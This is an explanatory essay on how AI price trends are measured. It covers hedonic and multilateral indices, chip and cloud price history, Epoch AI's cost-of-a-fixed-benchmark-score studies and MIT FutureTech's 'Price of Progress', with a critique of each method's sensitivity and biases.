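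The last column uses a multilateral index, which compares all the months with each other instead of only neighbouring ones. The GEKS method, named after the statisticians Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc, calculates a Fisher index for every pair of months. To get the change from month 0 to month t, it goes through each month m in turn and takes the geometric mean of the results:

GEKS(0, t) = [product over all m of Fisher(0, m) × Fisher(m, t)]^(1/M)

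Here M is the number of months. The change from month 1 to month 4 is the same whether we compare the two months directly or multiply the monthly changes, so drift can't build up within the set. The index is still slightly off in month 3, when spending is most unusual. A time-dummy regression over many months also gives the same result either way, because it estimates all the monthly constants together.

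The drawback is that each new month of data changes the results for all earlier months, and an agency can't keep revising a consumer price index that contracts and pensions depend on. The usual compromise is a rolling window. Each month, the statistician runs the multilateral method on, say, the latest 13 months and splices the most recent change onto the published series. The splices can bring back some drift, since overlapping windows may give different results for the months they share.

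The length of the time window also matters for quality adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* describes splitting many years of data into a series of regressions, each covering two or more neighbouring periods. A short window lets the market price of quality change from one regression to the next, but leaves fewer products in each regression. Zhu uses a rolling window for the main AI index.

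### When posted prices stop falling

The official methods had a different weakness with microprocessors, the main chips in computers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics priced them with a matched-model index, which worked while Intel, the dominant producer, kept cutting the prices of its older chips, but worked less well once those cuts became less common. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 or 2001 within a year of its release. Intel did so for only about 20% of those it introduced between 2010 and 2012.

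Chips were still improving, but now almost entirely through new models. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of Intel's i5-6400, which went on sale in 2015 at $182. Its replacement, the i5-7400, arrived in early 2017 at the same price and ran faster, with the same core count, cache and rated power. A matched-model index shows no change here. Zhu finds the same price stickiness in AI models.

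Nobody outside Intel knows how many buyers paid the posted prices. Intel may have offered growing discounts on older chips, or it may have kept prices up and sold fewer of them. Either way, the old list prices are misleading, so Byrne and colleagues preferred to use only the prices from each chip's first four quarters. They regressed the log price on performance and a dummy for the second year, separately for each pair of adjacent years, and chained the results.

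They measured performance with benchmark scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that sets standard tests for computing equipment. The scores combine tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. Earlier studies had mostly used technical specifications, and until about 2004 clock speed was a good guide to what a chip could do. Then overheating stopped clock speeds from rising, and Intel improved performance by adding processor cores and redesigning them. The choice of quality measure, which had made little difference until then, began to matter a great deal.

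| Average annual price change | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Benchmark scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical specifications, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical specifications, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

Performance that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost $11 in 2013 at the 42% rate of decline and $78 at the official 6% rate. In 2000–04, however, when Intel was still cutting the prices of its older chips, the official index fell faster than the hedonic indices.

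The 42% rate depends heavily on a single year. From 2010 to 2011 the regression implies a 64% fall, which accounts for nearly half of the log decline over the four years. The average fall in the other three years was about 32%. The rate also reflects how steeply prices rose with performance. The coefficient on performance was about 2.6 in those years, so a chip with twice the performance of another sold for about six times as much. The regression therefore treats a faster chip at an unchanged price as a very large price cut.

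A cruder calculation avoids the regression. The average list price of new chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, and performance rose 29% a year between 2004 and 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price per unit of performance fell roughly 31% a year. The periods don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 31% and 6%.

### Flamm's opposite result

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, also used Intel's price lists but found almost the reverse. His hedonic index fell 49.6% a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004, but only 3.5% a year from November 2010 to July 2014. Over the later period, the official index fell 4.2% a year. Flamm's matched-model index, built from the same list prices as his hedonic index, fell 2.3% a year, so the hedonic adjustment made the measured decline only slightly faster.

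Flamm used all the list prices and about a dozen characteristics, including clock speed, cores, memory bandwidth, power use and architecture (the chip's basic design). He argues that a benchmark score can at best capture what buyers want, whereas prices also depend on what a chip costs to make, so leaving out characteristics that affect cost can bias the estimated price change. In his simulation, the quality-adjusted price of chips falls by exactly $10, but a regression that controls only for speed estimates a fall of $75.

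Flamm's simulation shows that the bias is possible, but its size depends on the numbers he chose. His stronger evidence comes from Sawyer and So, who used real Intel prices and added technical characteristics to the benchmark regression. Statistical tests clearly favoured keeping these characteristics, and the estimated price decline became much smaller. Flamm adds that Intel sells most of a chip's volume after its first year, so early prices come from a period when relatively few people were buying.

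However, Flamm's regression also has a problem when prices are static, because it gives each architecture a separate price level. If a new architecture offers better value, the regression attributes the improvement to that architecture's price level instead of the time dummy, which depends mostly on older chips whose prices have hardly moved. The hedonic index then behaves much like a matched-model index.

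Adams and Sawyer show a similar effect with Intel chips from late 2017. A standard time-dummy regression estimated a price fall of about 2.6% over one quarter, too small to distinguish from zero. When they added markers for chips entering or leaving the market, the time dummy became exactly zero. But the entry marker showed that new chips were about 27% cheaper than continuing chips with the same characteristics, a difference the time dummy alone did not reveal.

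Production costs don't show which estimate is right either. Figures that Intel gave its investors imply that the cost of making a transistor fell by 13% to 19% a year between 2010 and 2014. Flamm's index is consistent with this if Intel kept most of the savings, and he notes that Intel began a determined effort to raise its profit margins around 2010. He also points out that Intel substantially revised its cost history between 2012 and 2015. The true rate for 2009–13 probably lies between the two estimates, but the evidence doesn't show where.

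The Bureau of Labor Statistics drew on both sides when it switched its microprocessor index to a time-dummy regression in 2018. The regression uses technical characteristics, as Flamm recommends, but leaves out chips more than 15 months old. Adams and Sawyer tested this method against more flexible ones on thousands of simulated chips. When samples were about as small as Intel's actual product range, the simple regression came closest to the results for the whole simulated market, because its estimates varied least from one sample to the next. The more flexible methods had less bias in principle but needed more data. A monthly AI index with only a few dozen models would face the same choice between simple and flexible methods.

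### Renting computers by the hour

Cloud services resemble AI more than chips do, because customers rent computing and never own the machine. Zhu lists several attempts to measure their prices. Byrne and Sichel, with Carol Corrado, built hedonic indices for Amazon's computing and database services and a matched-model index for its storage, and found that prices fell rapidly.

At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Sawyer and Claire O'Bryan tried time-dummy regressions on the hourly prices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from 2017 to 2019. Their quality variables included memory, storage and processor performance. Amazon's index moved in only two of the eight pairs of quarters, the two in which services entered or left the sample. The log changes were −0.03 and +0.07, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, so neither was clearly different from zero. Google changed nothing for almost two years.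 The regressions explained more than 90% of the price differences between services, but they did not help much with measuring change over time because so little changed.

Amazon's processor performance could at first be measured with a unit that the company published itself, but Amazon had stopped publishing it by 2021. The processors' technical specifications gave similar results, so the Bureau could use those instead, although the history of clock speed shows that specifications can become poor measures of performance. Independent benchmarks covered too few of the processors to be useful. Because a seller can stop publishing its own quality measure, an index that relies on one needs an alternative ready.

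### What a hedonic index leaves out

Even a well-estimated hedonic index doesn't measure how much buyers have gained. Sherwin Rosen explained why in 1974. The regression traces the prices at which buyers and sellers trade at different levels of quality, so its slope depends on both what buyers will pay for more quality and what it costs sellers to provide it. When a few companies dominate the market, their profit margins affect the slope too. The coefficient b is therefore a market price for capability, not its value to a typical user or the cost of producing it.

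The index can still put a limit on the change in buyers' cost of living, as Ariel Pakes showed in 2003. In the earlier imputation example, Model A's capability cost $10 before Model B's release and an estimated $7.28 after it. A's buyer can now get the same capability for $7.28, and might do better by spending that money on a different model. Keeping this buyer as well off as before therefore costs at most $7.28, a fall of at least 27%.

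This argument assumes that somebody sells A's capability at the estimated price. Flamm quotes Pakes on a case where much of the range disappeared. In June 2006, twelve high-performance chips were priced between $400 and $1,000. By October, after Intel had launched its Core 2 Duo, only two were left, and both cost less than $600. A regression still estimates prices for chips in the gap, even though nobody could buy them.

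A hedonic index can also understate the gains from new technology. In the panel discussion with Denison and colleagues, Griliches imagined a market with only three small computers, in which some buyers want a bigger one. When a bigger one appears, its price is exactly what the regression would have predicted from the small ones. The index shows no change, even though these buyers can now get something that was not on sale before at any price. Griliches thought that such cases make hedonic indices understate the gains overall. He also noted that the indices leave out the loss to people whose preferred model disappears. Many ChatGPT subscribers had this kind of loss when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025.

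## Epoch AI's price of reaching a fixed benchmark score

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, fixes a score on a benchmark, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and measures how fast that lowest price falls. This method prices only real products, whereas a hedonic regression can put a price on a level of quality that nobody sells. Epoch AI's method also needs no estimate of what buyers pay for quality and no data on spending, and its results are easy to explain. The price declines it finds are among the fastest published for AI.

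### Following the cheapest model

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a minimum score. In its first study, Epoch AI used the scores at which a new model beat every earlier one.
2. List the models that reach the score, in order of release. If a provider later changes a model's price, enter it again with the new price and date.
3. Keep a model only if it costs less than every earlier model on the list.
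4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the remaining prices:

ln(price) = a − r × (years since the first model)

The slope r is the log rate of decline. Epoch AI fitted a line only where at least four prices remained.

One of its examples uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 33%, assuming the original version did as well as a slightly later one. The prices below are averages that weight input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens.

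| Date | Cheapest model with at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the decline from the first price to the last is about 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts at $53 and ends at 8 cents, neither of which matches the actual price. A constant rate describes these prices poorly because they fell twelvefold in one week of 2024 and by only a cent in the last seven months.

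### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, could reach that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. The price of scoring 83%, which GPT-4 first did in March 2023, fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year. But OpenAI's best model when the article appeared, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

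Epoch AI's larger study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, followed in March 2025. It covered six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest decline was for coding at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the fastest was for GPQA Diamond at the level of GPT-4o. When Epoch AI used only prices from January 2024 onwards, the median rose to 200-fold a year.

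The study used prices per token, so it left out reasoning models, which write many more tokens to reach the same score. For six of the trends, Epoch AI also calculated the cost of running the whole test. The two measures fell at similar rates, although for the trend where they differed most, one fell 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold.

### The 2026 report

By 2026, a study without reasoning models would have missed most of the frontier. In September of that year, Emberson and Roodman (2026) switched from price per token to cost per question in *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

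The cheapest way to reach a given score depends on how a model is run as well as which model it is. A model's cost and score both change with its level of reasoning effort and with any limit on the number of tokens it can generate. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 33.9 at low effort and 50.1 at the "xhigh" setting on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Each model therefore has a curve of cost against performance, and the frontier is the lowest cost at each score across all the curves.

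Because the score is fixed, dividing by the success rate to get a cost per success would change the level of the series but not its rate of decline.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the results:

| | Fall per quarter | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13 |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
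| When a score is first reached | 66% | 75 |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

The main data begin in 2023, but Roodman and Bye take coarser evidence to suggest that the average rate goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. Other methods that use the cost of running benchmarks give somewhat lower figures. For instance, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a regression in *The Price of Progress* to estimate a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

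Roodman and Bye compare the average with other technologies and find that AI's price has fallen 4 times as fast as DNA sequencing's, 6 times as fast as computing's and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These appear to be ratios of log rates. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of 0.14 a year, and AI's rate of 2.56 is 18 times that. But the battery figure averages 33 years, while the AI figure covers a much shorter period near the start of the market. TechSpot also notes that the computing data stop in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. The comparison shows that AI's price fell exceptionally fast at the start, but it gives much less evidence about whether the pace will last.

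### Why the decline slows with age

In logs, a price fall of 32% a quarter is only about a third as fast as one of 66% (0.39 against 1.08), although 32% is about half of 66%. Because these rates compound, the price falls by a factor of 4.7 a year in the first case and 75 in the second.

The difference matters a great deal when forecasting, for example, how much cheaper it will be to reach a score two years after a model first reaches it.

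| Assumption | Times cheaper after two years |
|---|---|
| The rate for a two-year-old score throughout | 22 |
| The average rate throughout | 169 |
| A steady slide in the log rate from 1.08 to 0.39 a quarter | 350 |
| The initial rate throughout | 5,600 |

The third row is closest to what Roodman and Bye describe, but they give only the rates at the two ends, so the steady decline between them is an assumption. The average rate would underestimate the fall in price for a new score and overestimate it for a score that models reached two years ago.

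Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. The GPT-4 example fits this only in part. The price did level off in 2024, but it also fell slowly in its first eight months, at about fourfold a year. The steep drop came about a year after GPT-4's launch, when Anthropic and Google released small models that were good enough to reach the same score. Competition could still explain this pattern if it can arrive late. In that case, a forecaster would need to watch for cheap rivals as well as count the months since a score was first reached.

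The slowdown is also an average over many scores, and individual benchmarks can follow quite different patterns. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An extrapolation made in early 2026 would have missed that drop.

### The 725-fold example

The report's best-known figure is for scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. Reaching that score cost an average of $0.30 a question on 31 January 2025. A little under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question. Using the unrounded costs, Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall.

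The 725-fold fall in cost over 1.5 years is an extreme case and shouldn't be used to represent the trend. It equals about 81-fold a year (the natural log of 725 is 6.59, or 4.39 per year), six times the average of 13-fold. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen 47-fold over the same period, and a question would still have cost more than half a cent. Even at the sliding rate for a new score, the cost would have fallen only about 136-fold.

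The starting point is also in some doubt. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, as does Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, a blog post on the report. But the model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 was the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 followed on 16 April.

The cost fits o3 better than the date does. At launch, o3 charged $40 per million output tokens, so 30 cents paid for about 7,500 tokens, a plausible amount of reasoning for a hard question. At o3-mini's launch price of $4.40, 30 cents would have paid for 68,000. The example may therefore combine one model's date with the other's cost, and correcting it could move the rate a long way in either direction:

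- If the starting point is o3 in April, the same fall took about 15 months, which is roughly 190-fold a year.
- If it is o3-mini in January and the model used 7,500 tokens a question, the starting cost was 3.3 cents. The fall is then about 80-fold in total, or 19-fold a year.

The token count in the second case is a guess. Still, a single pair of prices is a weak basis for an annual rate, and the estimates from many scores and models are more reliable.

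### How much depends on the chosen score

Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They consider their numbers reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact. The prices behind the 2025 study show how inexact such numbers can be. On GPQA Diamond alone, four minimum scores give these rates:

| Minimum score | First model to reach it | Prices in the fit | Times cheaper per year |
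|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | 40 |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 47 |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | about 900 |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | about 250 |

Raising the required score from 50% to 53% makes the measured price decline almost 20 times as steep. The 900-fold figure comes from four models over seven months, and the last of them, Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi 4, scored exactly 53%. If it had scored one point lower, the next models to set a lower price would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the rate would have been about 150-fold.

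A one-point difference is well within the noise. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 points, and its results differed by an average of 2.9 points from those of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

This noise doesn't cancel out, because the method keeps only the cheapest model that passes. If the passing score is 53% and the standard error is 3 points, a cheap model whose true score is 50% has a 16% chance of passing. If ten such models take the test, the chance that at least one passes is over 80%, and the frontier then drops to that model's price and stays there. An expensive model that passes by luck has no effect once a cheaper one has passed. As more cheap models come close to a given score, the measured price will tend to fall faster than the true one. Running each test several times or requiring models to pass by a clear margin would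 reduce the problem.

A different weakness is that guessing can account for most of a low target score. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so guessing alone would score about 25%. A model that knew one answer in nine and guessed the rest would score about 33%. The 40-fold trend at GPT-4's level therefore describes the price of very little scientific knowledge, however capable GPT-4 was in other ways.

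Epoch AI may also have missed some cheap models. It thinks this would hardly change the trends, since the cheapest model at a given performance level tends to be well known. That seems right for the longer trends, but one missing model could greatly change a trend fitted to four prices.

### Small models that do well on tests

A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may not be able to replace it. Phi 4, which cost $0.12 per million tokens, equalled GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and beat it by 65% to 48% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. That made it a bargain for science and mathematics questions, but Epoch AI's own data show that it hadn't reached the same level in general conversation. It ranked below the older GPT-4 Turbo in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

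This does not mean that Microsoft trained the model on the test questions, and a high score can reflect real skill at exams. But developers can also raise a score without improving much else, either by accidentally including test questions in the training data (contamination) or by designing the training around a benchmark. Appenzeller acknowledged that both could affect MMLU. Epoch AI gave the same warning and added that using benchmarks to guide training seemed to have become more common since 2024.

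Score inflation biases the price trend when it is greater for later or cheaper models, because those models then reach a benchmark score that the original expensive model reached without inflation. Inflation that was the same for every model in every year would barely change the trend. The price decline that Epoch AI measured sped up in 2024, just when it suspected that this kind of training was spreading, and the prices alone can't show how much of the acceleration was real.

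Zhu found a related problem in a hedonic index. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models but moved the price index considerably. A stable leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee a stable price index, which depends on how far apart the models are. A threshold is similarly sensitive, since a few points can decide whether a model counts. The best protection is to use new questions that no developer has seen and test the old models on them too.

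### Prices below cost

AI companies have been losing large amounts of money, and in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked whether the price decline partly reflects subsidies from investors. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter if the losses were added back.

If providers charged 50% more than their costs in 2023 and only half their costs in 2026, that change would cut prices to a third without any improvement in technology. At 13-fold a year, prices fell about 2,200-fold over the three years. Without the change in pricing, they would have fallen about 730-fold, or 9-fold a year, which is still very fast. The ratio of price to cost would have to have fallen 47-fold to explain half of the decline on a log scale.

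Over six months, the same swing would explain nearly all of the fall in price, since prices fall only 3.6-fold in that time at the average rate. Subsidies are therefore a stronger objection to a short series or a single large price cut than to the three-year trend.

In 2025 Epoch AI said that lower profit margins might explain some of the decline, but it found no clear evidence that they did. For open-weight models without a price from their developer, it used the median price across the companies that host them, which limits the effect of any one company selling at a loss. The GPQA example lacks this safeguard because it ends with OpenAI's price for its own model.

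Tabarrok takes the report to mean that leading models are becoming cheaper to run. The trend makes that very likely, but the report measures what customers pay, which can change differently from what the models cost to run. Price is the right measure for someone who wants to know when a capability will fit a given budget, as long as the price lasts. A price subsidized by investors could rise again, and a method that records only lower prices would miss the increase.

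Another reader, Mira, objected that the price leaves out part of the cost of finished work, which also requires retries, checking and often a person's approval. Mira expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### A new top score has no earlier price

The method also cannot measure a price change when a model first reaches a score, because there is no earlier price to compare with. CatalystNeuro describes a project that needed a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and decide whether each had reused certain data. In August 2026 this cost a little over $100. In March, the same level of capability would have cost several thousand dollars, and a year earlier no model on sale was good enough.

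A threshold series for this capability would start with the first price and record the fall to about $100. It would leave out the change from impossible to possible, which arguably mattered more. If developers spent a year raising the top score without changing the prices of their older models, every existing series would be flat for that year.

Measuring from the first price also means starting at or near the highest price. CatalystNeuro calculates that the price of reaching one level of the Artificial Analysis index fell 56-fold in under six months, from $1.22 to $0.022 a task. At that rate, the price would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year, but CatalystNeuro's own estimate is far lower, about a hundredfold in a year.

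The rates for new scores apply only once someone sells access, so they can't be used to date a dangerous capability that a developer has built but never put on sale.

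## The cost of running a whole benchmark: "The Price of Progress"

*The Price of Progress* estimates that AI at a fixed level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, which is slower than most of Epoch AI's rates. Unlike the threshold studies, it also tries to work out how much of the fall comes from better technology. Gundlach and three colleagues in MIT's FutureTech group posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Their first abstract noted that much of the progress on benchmarks had relied on more costly models, and the revised one adds an estimate of how fast the cost of running the best models is rising.

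### Pricing the full run

Their unit is the cost of putting a model through an entire benchmark:

benchmark cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Unlike a price per token, this includes the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

The token counts and scores come from Epoch AI's runs of three tests. GPQA Diamond covers science, SWE-bench Verified covers software bugs, and the third test is a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, students on an olympiad training programme wrote its 45 problems.

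Past prices were harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues went through old copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages in the Internet Archive, dating from April 2024 to November 2025, and took the lowest input and output prices for each model. This gave them 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. When a model's price changed, they entered the model again as a new data point. They found only one proprietary model whose price had changed, so nearly all the decline among proprietary models comes from new releases, and a matched-model index would have missed it.

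"The Price of Progress" excludes price rises and prices of zero, the latter of which it treats as promotions. The rises generally happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. Excluding them makes sense for measuring technology, but a customer who still depends on the old model has to pay more.

### One rate for all scores

The main regression is:

ln(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

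Here t is time in years, and logit(score) = ln[score ÷ (1 − score)]. This regression is similar to the time-dummy regression from the first section, but it uses a linear time trend instead of a separate constant for each period, and a single benchmark instead of general capability. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at any one time. β₂ is the annual log change in cost at a fixed score, so a β₂ of −1.67 means the cost falls 5.3-fold a year.

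The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A score of 50% rises to 73% when its logit increases by one, and to 88% when it increases by two. Gundlach and colleagues chose the logit because earlier studies had found that scores follow a logistic curve as the logarithm of computing power grows.

"The Price of Progress" bases its main estimates only on models on the Pareto frontier, those for which no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. The table gives the factor by which the cost of reaching a fixed score fell per year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. A factor below 1 means the cost rose.

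| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto frontier | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Pareto frontier, open-weight only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few models |
| All | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | too few models |

The headline range of 5 to 10 is a rounded summary of the first row. For software, the interval includes a price rise, so the data don't establish that fixing a bug got cheaper.

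Costs fell more slowly across all models than on the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also care about speed and other skills, so a model that seems poor value on one test may be good value elsewhere. The selection rule could also contribute by making the frontier's trend line steeper. The earliest models have few competitors and stay in the sample at almost any price, while a later model must be cheap or set a record to be included.

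A single regression also assumes that the cost of reaching any given score falls at the same rate. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues sorted the models into bands by GPQA score and fitted a line through the successive record-low costs in each band. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. A line fit the 40% to 60% band poorly because the cost there dropped suddenly. Open-weight models showed no such drop, so Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused it.

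The 5.3-fold rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the price of any particular score fell. The gap between the bands may also depend more on how long ago models first reached those scores than on how difficult the scores are. Most of the fall in the price of GPT-4's GPQA score, which is in the bottom band, happened before the data begin in April 2024. Models first reached the highest scores later, so the data include the steep early part of their price decline. Nineteen months of data is not enough to separate the two explanations.

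Gundlach and colleagues say they found slower declines than Epoch AI did in 2025 because they account for token use, their data start later and they include many more models. The later start can't explain Epoch AI's 900-fold rate, which comes from May to December 2024. A line fitted to 53 prices depends much less on any one cheap model than a line fitted to four.

### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

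A benchmark run can get cheaper because the model needs less computation, because computation costs less, or because the seller accepts a smaller markup. The annual factors multiply:

fall in cost = gain from algorithms × gain from hardware × fall in markups

Gundlach and colleagues deal with markups by restricting the analysis to open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving it. Using only open-weight models on the Pareto frontier, they find that prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on Mock AIME. They then divide by about 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. This leaves 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) and 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9), which they report as algorithmic progress of "around 3×" a year.

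They attribute the difference between proprietary and open-weight models to competition. The version below compares all frontier models with the open-weight ones.

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a log scale, algorithms account for 70% of the fall in cost on GPQA Diamond and 48% on Mock AIME. The remainder is very uncertain because the intervals for the two groups of models overlap almost completely on GPQA Diamond and partly on Mock AIME.

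The threefold figure depends most on the restriction to the Pareto frontier. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware adjustment, the factor is 0.85, which taken literally means that algorithms got worse. That is hard to believe, but the result shows that the threefold rate applies to the open-weight models with the best performance for their price, not to open-weight models in general.

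The method works even if hosts charge more than serving costs them, as long as their markup stays constant. Suppose hosts charged twice their costs in April 2024 and 1.2 times their costs in November 2025. Shrinking markups would account for a 1.4-fold fall in prices each year, and the rate for algorithms would be 2.3 instead of 3.2. In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agreed with a commenter that many hosts set their prices with fast responses in mind. They hoped that using the cheapest host's price would limit the problem, but knew of no data that could test this.

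The hardware adjustment seems to contain an error. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, but Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, which is the same as a 43% gain in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead raises the GPQA estimate to 3.5. But a newer Epoch AI series, weighted by what buyers spent on each chip, gives a gain of 49% a year (36–66%), which brings the estimate back to 3.1. The gain was also uneven across years. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, and dividing by 1.91 would lower the estimate to 2.4. This probably overcorrects, since hosts also run older chips.

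Peak chip speed may understate what hardware contributes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from November 2026, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If some of that gap comes from hardware features such as faster memory, the method would count that part as algorithmic progress.

"Algorithms" is a broad label here. It includes better training data, storing a model's numbers at lower precision, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. It also includes distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, and training a small model for unusually long. These last two make a model cheaper to run partly by spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation can cut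 the computation needed to run a model about tenfold. A bigger training budget can therefore be mistaken for a better algorithm.

### Other evidence for the threefold rate

In the LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues had instead compared old and new models at mid-2025 prices, so every model ran on current hardware and there was no hardware trend to remove. A regression using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, gave a price decline of 3- to 4-fold a year for open-weight models. Tracking the cheapest model in each score band gave about 12-fold. The choice of method alone changed the estimate by a factor of three or more.

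The outside study that "The Price of Progress" cites in support is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found a 3.1-fold gain from better models between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year, with the effect of hardware removed. That gain is in accuracy per watt. The share of queries on which small models did at least as well as a frontier model rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, which doesn't measure how much the cost of reaching a fixed score fell.

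Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, uses the 3.2-fold estimate to ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more computing power or staff. Because the estimate comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli gives it half the weight and gives the rest to three estimates based on training, for an average of about 2.5-fold a year. In the simulations, self-sustaining acceleration never happens when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and it happens 85% of the time in the fastest fifth. The result depends so much on the rate of progress that the 3.2-fold estimate, which could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8, can't settle the question.

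### The best score keeps getting more expensive

While the cost of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This estimate is based on the models that set a new record on each benchmark. There were only seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the others, so the range is rough.

Three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, show how both trends can hold. The leaderboard doesn't separate input from output tokens, so the costs in the last column are calculated with every token at the output price and are upper limits.

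| Model | Score | Output price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3% | $15.00 | 1,740 | 2.6 cents |
| GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025) | 50.8% | $0.40 | 2,020 | 0.08 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 91.7% | $12.00 | 8,370 | 10 cents |

The cost of matching GPT-4o's score fell by a factor of about 32 within a year. But the cost per question of using a leading model rose nearly fourfold over 18 months, even though the price per token fell by a fifth. The real increase was probably larger, because charging every token at the output price overstates GPT-4o's cost the most. Its answers are short, so the question makes up a larger share of its tokens.

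If the cost of a fixed score falls 5.3-fold a year and the cost of the best score triples (the low end of the range), today's best score costs about 16 times (3 × 5.3) as much as last year's best score does today.

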